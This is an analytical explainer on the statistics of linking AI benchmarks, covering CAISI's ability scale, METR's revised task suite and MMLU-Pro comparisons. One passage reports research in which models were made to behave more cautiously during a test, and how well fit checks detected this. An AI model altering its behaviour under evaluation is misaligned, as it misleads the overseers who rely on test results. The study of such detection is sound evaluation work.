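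Equal weight does not give equal influence either. A task gives the most information about a model when the outcome is most uncertain. Under the one-parameter formula, the information from a task is P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of success. That is 0.25 when P is 50% but only about 0.04 when P is 96%. The four models for which CAISI published detailed scores all solved at least 90% of the questions on each mathematics benchmark, so mathematics does little to separate them even though it has a fifth of the weight.

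For tasks that require tools, an AI model runs inside agent software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. As the Stanford AIMS Lab points out, the test-taker is the model and the software together, so the estimated ability partly reflects the software. CAISI used the same basic agent program and budgets for every model, allowing one million weighted tokens on two of the benchmarks and 500,000 on a third. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes. Each output token counts in full, each new input token counts 23%, and every token the model processes as input, including repeats, adds another 2%.

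CAISI reports abilities in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings:

| AI model | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 | 1,232–1,288 |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 | 972–1,026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 772–828 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 703–795 |

Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, which is 2.3 steps of 200, so its odds are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times as high. In CAISI's later reports, 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds, which gives a factor of 14.1 instead. The two results differ because a tenfold increase per 400 points is a factor of 3.16 per 200 points, which the earlier report apparently rounded to three.

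The gap is about 2.65 logits. GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if V4 Pro has an even chance of solving it, and about 60% of the time if V4 Pro has a 10% chance. Each estimate has a margin of 28 points, so if the two errors are independent, the gap has a margin of about 40. With the odds tripling every 200 points, that range puts GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task at between 10 and 16 times V4 Pro's.

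### What individual tasks add to average scores

A factor of 12.5 seems too large given the published averages. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. Converted to odds, these averages differ by a factor of only 4.4.

Part of the explanation is that averages hide the size of a gap when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, spaced four logits apart, and one AI model is 2.65 logits above another:

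| Tasks | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 50% | 93% |
| Hard | 2% | 21% |
| Average | 50% | 71% |

The stronger model's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times the weaker one's, but the odds calculated from their average scores differ by a factor of 2.5. Both models solve nearly all the easy tasks and fail most of the hard ones, so they differ mainly on the medium tasks. Epoch corrects for this by estimating a slope for each benchmark, while CAISI can estimate the spread of task difficulties directly.

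Results on individual tasks also make it possible to compare models that attempted different tasks. In simulations, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that simple averages become unreliable for ranking when results are sparse and the tasks differ greatly in difficulty, while IRT recovers the true order. However, there were only 8 to 12 simulated test-takers, and they followed the two-parameter formula. The result supports IRT where its assumptions hold, but cannot show whether they hold for real AI models.

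### The assumption of equal discrimination

CAISI says it chose the one-parameter formula because it is simple and predicts results well. The formula is appealing for linking because it offers what the Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* calls test-free measurement, but this depends on the assumption that every task separates strong from weak models equally sharply.

CAISI's two software benchmarks show different gaps between the same two models. From GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.5, scores rise from 73% to 81% on SWE-bench Verified and from 41% to 78% on PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another language. The one-parameter formula can explain the small rise on SWE-bench Verified only if most of the benchmark's tasks are either easy or nearly impossible for both models. Another possibility is that the tasks discriminate weakly between stronger and weaker models, perhaps because success depends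 partly on luck or on how a model reads unclear instructions.

Task-level results can distinguish these explanations. If difficulty is responsible, the models will mostly fail the same tasks, and if discrimination is low, their failures will be more scattered. Unlike a two-parameter fit, CAISI's fit does not use this pattern, and CAISI's reports include no figures comparing the two formulas.

The choice of formula matters when linking benchmarks whose tasks discriminate differently. Suppose the tasks on a new benchmark discriminate half as sharply as those on the old one, and an AI model two logits above a reference model has taken only the new benchmark. The one-parameter formula will place it about one logit above the reference model, so a harm table would give too low a probability. If the new tasks discriminated more sharply than the old ones, the probability would be too high.

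The formula also does not account for guessing, although GPQA-Diamond, one of CAISI's science benchmarks, is multiple-choice. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) instead gives each item its own discrimination and each multiple-choice question a minimum chance of being answered correctly by guessing. This minimum matters mainly for the older, weaker models that help link the benchmarks.

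Discrimination is especially useful when scores are near the ceiling. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 AI models scored above 95% on a set of harmful requests. A two-parameter fit still spread the models over abilities from 1.19 to 6.06 because it accounted for which items each had failed. CAISI's formula ignores that information. The finer ranking may be unreliable, though, because models so close to a perfect score have failed very few items.

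### A score estimated from part of a benchmark

The table of results for DeepSeek V4 Pro includes a small example of linking. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking exercises. V4 Pro attempted only some of them, and CAISI used IRT to estimate that it would have solved 32% of the whole set.

In such a calculation, the tasks that the model attempted serve as anchor items, whose difficulties are known from other models. Suppose half the tasks on a benchmark have a difficulty of −1 and the other half a difficulty of 2. A model attempts 20 of the easier tasks and solves 12, or 60%. This puts its ability at

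θ = −1 + ln(12 / 8) = −0.59

At that ability, the formula predicts success on about 7% of the harder tasks. The estimate for the whole benchmark is the average of 60% and 7%, or about 33%, so reporting 60% as the model's score would have greatly overstated its performance.

The prediction for the harder tasks depends entirely on the formula. If the model can do routine exercises but loses track during long ones, it may solve none of the harder tasks. CAISI does not say how many tasks V4 Pro attempted or whether its results in other domains also influenced the estimate. If they did, strong mathematics results could have raised its hacking score. The GLM-5.2 assessment repeats the 32% without a margin of error, although it gives one for every model that took the full benchmark.

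### The developer's benchmarks and CAISI's

DeepSeek's own results suggest that V4 Pro is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference comes largely from the choice of benchmarks, as CAISI's scores for Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro show:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% |
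| FrontierScience (science) | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% (estimated) |

The two models would look level on the first three rows alone, but V4 Pro would look far behind on the last three, none of which appear in DeepSeek's report. CAISI had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them because V4 Pro did badly. Still, a different set would have given a different number.

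DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro on material close to the well-known tests, which could explain the pattern. This explanation fits the fact that PortBench is secret and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions. V4 Pro may instead be weaker at long tasks that involve tools. The scores are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

The published intervals do not cover this gap, whatever its cause. If V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6, it would be 199 points higher on CAISI's scale, about seven times the stated margin of 28. That margin reflects the uncertainty in V4 Pro's position given these benchmarks. An evaluator who wants to use the position to look up a harm probability also needs to know how much it would change with other benchmarks that test the same dangerous skill.

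The same issue arises with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai described its coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, and similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old. The results also depended on test conditions. CAISI ran the mathematics benchmarks with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. If GLM-5.2's SMT score of 97.8% fell by five percentage points, its odds of a correct answer would fall by a factor of more than three, or about 200 points on the scale.

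### The scale for hacking

For its hacking scale, CAISI fits the formula separately to four benchmarks. The two current ones are CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 weaknesses in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CAISI keeps two older ones, Cybench and CVE-Bench, which it calls "historical", because they help place models from different periods on the same scale.

CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of the American models for its capability tests, because a refusal would otherwise have counted as a failure and made a capable model look weak. With the safeguards off, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview each scored higher than the other on one of the two current benchmarks. The last column below shows the difference between each model's two scores in logits, which is a rough estimate of how much harder ExploitBench is than the other benchmark.

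| AI model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond | ExploitBench harder by (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% | 0.36 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% | 0.42 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% | 1.25 |

If both benchmarks measured one skill in the same unit, the four estimates would be about equal. The estimates from the two Anthropic models are close, but the one from GPT-5.5 is 0.9 logits higher, a larger gap than the published standard errors can account for. Four models are too few to establish a pattern by developer, and average scores are a crude basis for the calculation. Still, the result suggests that hacking involves more than one skill, so limiting the scale to one domain does not remove the problem that Epoch found in its general index.

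The US center and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. They could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they placed it on the hacking scale using only ExploitBench, where it scored 32%, so they gave it a wider interval than the other models.

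The table above shows that the same score on one benchmark can correspond to different scores on another, depending on a model's mix of skills. If Kimi K3's mix resembles Mythos Preview's, a score of 32% on ExploitBench corresponds to about 40% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. If it resembles GPT-5.5's, the same score corresponds to about 62%. Widening the interval to reflect the number of tasks does not account for this difference.

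A different kind of test supports at least the order of the two Chinese models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 was also ahead of GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. But the UK AISI and CAISI assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% there, compared with 21.4% two weeks earlier, and does not explain the change. The same model can therefore get different scores on the same benchmark, although this difference is worth only about 25 points on the scale.

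ExploitBench also awards partial credit. A model can earn up to 16 flags for each weakness, from making the program crash to running its own code. The one-parameter formula handles only success or failure, and CAISI does not explain how it enters partial credit. If it treats each flag as a separate task, the margins of error will be too narrow, because a model that earns the hardest flag will usually earn the easier ones too. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a form of IRT that accepts fractional results directly.

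CAISI could answer some of these questions by describing its method more fully. It promised a fuller description in May 2026, but its GLM-5.2 assessment adds only a one-page appendix, and its Kimi K3 assessment refers back to earlier reports. The closest published work is an earlier statistical paper by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), which estimates the difficulty of individual questions from the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. The paper uses a related family of statistical models but does not describe CAISI's scale.

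The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report relayed by 24-ore in *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*. But in November 2026 it asked for public comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks (announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

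### Estimating difficulty from 35 models

New York estimated the difficulty of its mathematics questions from the answers of more than 150,000 pupils. CAISI had 35 AI models. Even if all 35 attempted a task once and each had an even chance of solving it, the standard error of the task's difficulty would be

1 / √(35 × 0.25) = 0.34 logits

That is about 59 points on CAISI's scale. For a hard task that only five models have a realistic chance of solving, the standard error is at least 0.8 logits. If no model has solved a task, its difficulty has no finite estimate, just as a model with a perfect score has no finite ability estimate.

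These errors partly cancel when CAISI averages over hundreds of tasks to place a model. They matter more for a harm table, because the experts attached their probabilities to five Cybench tasks, and an error in one task's position moves a whole row.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested four estimation methods on simulated test results based on six real benchmarks. They set the true abilities and difficulties themselves, then checked how well each method recovered them across 18,000 combinations of conditions. The traditional methods were sometimes impractical for large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle them, but their rankings and task-level estimates could be unreliable when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve.

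Both conditions are common in AI evaluation. Models come in families and generations, so their abilities are likely to form clusters. CAISI does not name its estimation method, so it is hard to say how far the warning applies to its results. Its ranking of models far apart on the scale is probably more trustworthy than its difficulty estimate for any one task.

Small samples are also the best argument for the one-parameter formula. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a traditional minimum of 200 test-takers for a stable two-parameter fit. With only 15 AI models, the paper's two-parameter fit did not converge and produced abilities from −15.9 to 11.1, while the one-parameter fit worked. CAISI's 35 models are also far below 200, so adding a discrimination parameter for each question could replace a known simplification with large random errors.

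Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) took a middle way in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They fitted the two-parameter formula to results from up to 192 AI models, but added assumptions that pull extreme values towards more typical ones. To test the effect, they split the models into two halves, estimated the discriminations separately in each, and picked the 25 most discriminating items in the first half. On HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, these items kept 38% of their estimated discrimination in the second half without the added assumptions and 76% with them. On a similar benchmark, AdvBench, the figures were 28% and 68%. Even with almost 200 models, some of the apparent differences between items are noise.

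Some of the differences are real, however. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks they studied, and statistical tests rejected the one-parameter formula on all of them. These benchmarks measure behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, so the result does not prove that the formula fails equally badly for hacking tasks, but it is a good reason to check.

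### Three dimensions in eight safety benchmarks

In the same study, the researchers also tested whether the eight benchmarks measure one thing. For the 134 models with complete results, they estimated each model's ability separately on every benchmark and looked for a small number of underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. One dimension explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three 77%.

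They preferred three dimensions, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. One statistical criterion favoured two, and they acknowledge that they cannot clearly choose between two and three from their data. A single dimension fitted poorly by every measure they report.

The first dimension shows why a single safety scale would mislead. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A model that refuses more often can improve on HarmBench and do worse on OR-Bench-Hard. A program could still calculate a link between the two benchmarks, but a higher score on one would predict a lower score on the other.

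More surprisingly, HarmBench, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer each belong mainly to a different dimension, even though all three test whether models refuse harmful requests. AdvBench is grouped with a benchmark about health questions, and Do-Not-Answer with one about truthfulness. So if a successor benchmark covers the same subject as the old one, that is weak evidence that it measures the same skill.

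The scoring method may explain part of the pattern. AdvBench and the health benchmark both check answers for particular strings, while the four benchmarks in the refusal group all use language models as judges. Benchmarks that share a scoring method may also share its errors, and the resulting correlation can look like a common ability. Scoring the same answers differently would test this. Hacking exercises that require a secret string are less prone to such errors, though partial credit reintroduces some of them.

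Task-level results also let an evaluator check whether an individual model fits the scale. IRT predicts which tasks a model of a given ability should solve, so the evaluator can measure how far the model's actual results depart from that prediction. A model that fails many easy tasks but solves hard ones fits the scale poorly, and any harm probability based on its position is suspect.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this check on models they had instructed to behave more cautiously during a test. When the models were more cautious on only some HarmBench items, the check caught at least 80% of cases, while also flagging 10% of normal models. When the models were more cautious on every item, it caught only 35%, because the whole pattern shifted and looked like that of a model with a different ability. Comparing each model with its own earlier estimate caught 84% of these cases, but an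 evaluator testing a model for the first time has no earlier estimate.

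## METR's revised task suite and MMLU-Pro: links from six or seven models

CAISI used 35 AI models to connect its benchmarks. An organization that revises a single benchmark may have far fewer models to connect the old and new versions, because developers have withdrawn the older models or evaluators see little point in retesting them. When METR revised its task suite, only seven models had published scores on both versions, and a comparison of the knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro used six.

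### METR's change of tasks

METR times skilled people on software tasks, then fits an S-shaped curve to an AI model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced version 1.0 of its task suite with version 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition of 53 others or the estimate of how long they take people. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, 102 of them unchanged. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model earn credit without doing the task. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

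METR retested 14 of its 33 models, and its table of changes gives the old and new values for seven of them. The ranges in brackets are METR's confidence intervals.

| AI model | Change | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | −35% | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 1106 | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +7% | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
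| Claude Opus 4 | +18% | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| o3 | +29% | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell, one by a third and the other by more than half, while those of the other models rose. If the new tasks were simply harder or easier for their length, every horizon would have changed by about the same percentage. The best constant correction would multiply every old horizon by 0.96, giving 8.2 minutes for GPT-4 1106 instead of the measured 3.6, and 133 minutes for GPT-5 instead of the measured 214.

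METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. This matters because human working time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Replacing some tasks can therefore change a model's horizon even if the new ones take people just as long.

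METR also moved to different evaluation software. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, much as NAEP gave two versions of its reading test in the same year. Three horizons fell and two rose. The largest changes were GPT-4o's fall from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise from 122 to 164. Some of this is random variation between runs, and METR attributes only a small share of the revision's effect to the software. The new software cannot explain the fall in GPT-4 0314's horizon, because METR measured the model's new value with the old program before OpenAI withdrew it.

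### A slope above one

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint from August, Costa (2026) fitted a straight line to the logarithms of seven models' horizons on the old and new suites. If the new suite had changed every horizon by the same percentage, the slope would be 1. The fitted slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so each doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one.

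The values in METR's table give a slightly steeper line, with a slope of 1.26 and an interval from 1.08 to 1.45:

new horizon = 0.346 × (old horizon)^1.26

with both horizons in minutes. The two versions agree at about one hour. Below that the new horizon is shorter than the old one, and above it the new horizon is longer.

A correction METR made in March 2026 may explain why Costa's slope is lower. METR had been fitting its curves with a penalty that made them too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones (METR, 2026). If Costa used corrected values for version 1.1 but not for 1.0, the correction would have flattened the line.

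METR's estimates of the pace of progress also support a slope above 1. Since 2023, horizons have doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. The ratio is 1.26, the same as the slope, although METR did not use exactly the same models for both figures.

METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and used their old values alongside the new ones when it drew its long-term trend. The formula above would convert an old value of one minute to 21 seconds. But none of the seven models is that weak, so there is no evidence that the formula holds for values that low.

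The slope also depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4. Without them, METR's values give a slope of 1.03, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.47, and a constant increase of 23% fits the remaining five models well. To check the result, Costa left out one model at a time and got slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. This check always keeps at least one version of GPT-4, so it doesn't show the effect of removing both.

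Both versions of GPT-4 also have horizons in a range where minutes are a poor measure of ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task is for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises roughly with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in success rates can change a horizon a lot, so GPT-4 1106's fall from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes may reflect only a small change in measured ability.

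### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

Costa also compared MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Costa fitted a line to the scores of six models on both tests, using four scales. The last column below gives the slopes for an invented example in which three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on an old test. The new test is exactly one logit harder, so they score 36%, 52% and 77% on it.

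| Scale | Steps that count as equal | Slope, MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Slope, invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Equal multiples of the odds | 0.976 | 1.00 |
| Probit | Equal distances along a bell curve | 1.043 | 1.07 |
| Linear | Equal numbers of percentage points | 1.312 | 1.37 |
| Logarithmic | Equal multiples of the percentage | 1.984 | 1.89 |

In the invented example, every model's odds fall by the same factor, so the new test is a shifted version of the old one on the logit scale. In percentage points, the new test seems to spread the models out, with the best and worst 30 points apart on the old test and 41 on the new, because high scores are compressed near the old test's ceiling. The spreading appears even stronger on the logarithmic scale, because the best model's score is 1.5 times the worst model's on the old test and 2.2 times on the new.

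Costa's four slopes follow much the same pattern, so they do not contradict one another. Whether MMLU-Pro looks like a shifted MMLU depends on which score differences the analyst treats as equal. The logit and probit scales suit percentages better because they account for the limits at 0% and 100%, but Costa points out that this alone doesn't make either correct.

The choice matters most above the scores of the shared models, where an evaluator would want to place a new, stronger model. In the invented example, suppose such a model scores 92% on the new test. The logit scale converts this to 97% on the old test, while the straight line in percentage points converts it to 102%, which is impossible.

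A logit slope of 1 would not prove that the two tests measure the same thing. According to Costa, MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in its selection of questions, its answer options and the reasoning it requires. Changing the number of options can alter the slope even if the knowledge tested stays the same. If a test goes from four options per question to ten, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest would drop from 40% to 28%, while a model that knows 90% would drop only from 92.5% to 91%. The line through these two models' scores has a logit slope of 1.12. A slope near 1 can therefore result from several changes that cancel out. For this reason, Costa treats the comparison as a stress test of linking assumptions rather than as equating.

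### How many shared models a link needs

With so few models, a slope that looks like 1 may only mean that the comparison was too imprecise to detect a difference. Costa calculated how far the true slope would have to be from 1 for a comparison of this size to detect it 80% of the time, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The precision depends on three quantities:

standard error of the slope = scatter around the line / (spread of the old scores × √number of models)

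For the seven pairs in METR's table, the scatter is 0.37 doublings and the spread (the standard deviation) is 1.96 doublings, which gives a standard error of 0.07. With only seven models, the departure must be about 3.5 times the standard error, or 0.25. Costa's result for the MMLU comparison is almost the same.

A 25% error in the slope would be serious. Suppose two suites agree at one hour, and a model has a horizon of 16 hours on the old suite, four doublings above one hour. With a slope of 1, its horizon on the new suite is also 16 hours. With a slope of 1.25, it is five doublings higher, or 32 hours. Even a slope of 1.1 would give 21 hours, and a comparison of six or seven models would usually not detect the difference between slopes of 1 and 1.1.

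Costa estimates that, if the scatter and the spread stay as they are, detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 shared models for METR's suites and 23 for MMLU and MMLU-Pro. METR had tested only 14 models on version 1.1 when it released the suite, so it would have had too few even if all 14 were shared.

Choosing models with more widely spread old scores can reduce the number needed. Doubling the spread improves precision as much as quadrupling the number of models, so with the same scatter, about ten models would be enough for METR's suites instead of 31. Placing half the models at each end of the range would measure the slope most precisely, but could not show whether the relationship is curved. METR's seven models have this weakness, since none had an old horizon between 9 and 56 minutes, a gap that covers much of the flat range Nguyen and Fithian found. A better set would cover the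 whole range while avoiding scores near the floor or ceiling of either test, as in Epoch's index.

The models should also come from different families. OpenAI made four of METR's seven and Anthropic the other three. Related models often share strengths and weaknesses, so they tend to miss the line in the same direction. For clustered samples of this kind, statisticians use a rough formula for the number of independent observations:

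effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation between the departures of models in the same family. Thirty models in six families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, give only as much information as ten independent models. Costa's figures of 23 and 31 are therefore too low if many of the models are closely related. The formula is most accurate for a slope when the models in a family have similar old scores.

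Such a set would be easier to assemble from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their developers cannot withdraw them. METR's log lists several tested on the old suite, including DeepSeek-R1. But none of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's sample has a METR horizon in the record, which uses version 1.1.

### Errors in the old scores

Costa's method treats the old scores as exact, which Costa acknowledges as a limitation. Random errors in them make the line too flat. If the errors are independent of those in the new scores, the slope shrinks by the factor

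variance of the true old scores / (variance of the true old scores + variance of their errors)

If the true horizons have a standard deviation of two doublings and the errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling, the factor is 4 / 4.25, or 0.94, and the estimated slope is only slightly too low. If the models are more alike, and their true horizons also have a standard deviation of half a doubling, the factor is 0.5. A new test that is just a shifted version of the old one would then seem to halve the differences between models.

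This problem cannot explain why the slope for METR's suites is above 1, because it lowers the estimate. The suites also share many tasks, so some of their errors go in the same direction. These shared errors pull the estimate towards 1, so again the true slope is probably steeper.

METR's confidence intervals leave out errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by people fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including uncertainty about human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affected both suites equally would cancel out in a link between them, but METR revised the human times of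 26 tasks, so some of the error may remain.

### The upper limit of the new suite

The new suite soon had a ceiling problem too, and METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in a progress report for February 2026. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. None of the tasks takes people more than 30 hours. Of the 31 that take at least eight hours, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest.

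Close to this limit, a model's horizon depends strongly on details of the analysis. In March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The estimate fell to nine hours when METR replaced the model's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, because without failures on easy tasks the fitted curve is steeper and crosses 50% sooner. Leaving out METR's public tasks reduced the estimate to just over seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of them.

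In the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) described these capabilities as getting harder to measure. If an evaluator had transferred harm probabilities from version 1.0 of the task suite to version 1.1, the strongest models would have exceeded the new table's range within about four months.

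## Benchmarks extended with anchors chosen in advance

The seven models that connect METR's two task suites are those with published scores on both. A team that expects its benchmark to saturate can instead plan the link by deciding early which tasks to carry over and which AI models to keep testing. Several recent projects have done this, most of them to make testing cheaper, and their results also indicate how well a planned link holds.

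### Holding old items fixed

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) apply fixed-parameter calibration to language models in *Growing Pains*. They start with one dataset that a group of reference models has answered and fit an IRT formula to the results. A program groups similar items into clusters and keeps the most representative item of each cluster as an anchor. When they add another dataset, the anchors keep their old values, so the program estimates values only for the new items and then picks further anchors from among them. A new AI model answers only the anchors collected so far, and they use its answers to predict its score on every full dataset.

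The formula gives each model several abilities instead of one. With two abilities it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

Each item has a separate discrimination for each ability, and d is higher for easier items. Using several abilities helps with prediction, because a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in reading no longer has to be described by a single score. It is awkward for a harm table, because the rows follow a single order of difficulty and someone would have to decide which ability or mixture of abilities they refer to.

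Habba and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with 395 models, and on the 57 subjects of MMLU with 428 models. They added the datasets one at a time in random order and predicted each test model's score on the newest one. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by two to three percentage points on average, and the error was about the same at the end of the sequence as at the start. Re-estimating all the items at every step was no more accurate and took more computation with each addition.

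Errors in school scales accumulate from grade to grade, so we might have expected a worse result here. The experiment probably does better because each new dataset is linked to all the earlier anchors, not only to those of the dataset before it, and because the order is random, so later datasets are no harder on average than earlier ones. The experiment does not cover the case of successor benchmarks, which get harder at every step.

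Much of the accuracy also comes from asking 100 questions, however they are chosen. On the six datasets, the ranking of models from 100 random questions correlated at 0.91 with the full ranking, compared with 0.94 for the chosen anchors. With 25 questions the gap was wider, with correlations of 0.82 for random questions and 0.88 for anchors.

Even an error of two percentage points is serious near the ceiling. On a test with equally difficult items, predicting 98% instead of 96% throws off a model's estimated ability by 0.71 logits, compared with 0.08 for predicting 52% instead of 50%.

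When Habba and colleagues picked the most discriminating items as anchors instead of representative ones, the errors grew substantially, because those items were bunched in a narrow part of the range. On the six datasets, 25 reference models gave unstable results and about 100 gave reliable ones, although 25 were enough on MMLU. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so it could not supply 100 anchors even if the successor kept them all.

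Fixing the old values permanently also preserves their errors. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) proposes calibrating each period's results once and then combining them with the stored estimates. A simple way to combine two estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its squared standard error. If an item has a stored difficulty of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.3, and new results suggest 1.6 with a standard error of 0.6, the combined value is 1.12. As with joint calibration, each update shifts the estimated difficulties of the tasks to which the experts attached their probabilities.

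### Joining blocks through models that answered everything

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a system that selects the most informative items for each AI model as the test proceeds. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, ATLAS needs about 41 of the 5,600 items.

ATLAS depends on a bank of items with known properties. Fitting the three-parameter formula to thousands of items at once would take too much computing, so Li and colleagues divided the items into blocks of at least 100 and fitted each block separately. Every model had answered every item, so the researchers aligned the blocks with the mean-sigma method, using the shared models in place of anchor questions. An evaluator could link an old benchmark to its successor in the same way, as long as enough models score well above the floor and well below the ceiling on both.

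Li and colleagues also used ARC, a set of school science questions, to check whether the stored item properties work for models not used in the calibration. In one test they left out all 321 models of the Mixtral family, which differ in architecture from most of the others. In another they calibrated the items on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The table gives the average errors at the strictest precision setting.

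| Models tested | Error in ability | Error in predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.084 | 3.2 points |
| Mixtral family | 0.091 | 4.4 points |
| Later models | 0.126 | 4.4 points |

The abilities range from about −3 to 3, so even the largest error is small, although it is 1.5 times as large as in the random sample.

These figures are weaker evidence of constant difficulty than they seem. The error in ability is the difference between a model's result on the short test and its result on the whole bank, and both calculations use the same stored difficulties. If every item had become half a logit easier for newer models, both results would rise by half a logit and the error would hardly change. The predicted scores would not reveal the shift either, because a higher ability estimate would account for the higher scores. The tests therefore suggest that the items kept their order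 and spacing fairly well, but could not detect a shift common to all of them.

The later models may also resemble the earlier ones. Li and colleagues took their data from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) report in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* that most entries on that leaderboard are adaptations of a few base models. The Mixtral result is therefore more convincing.

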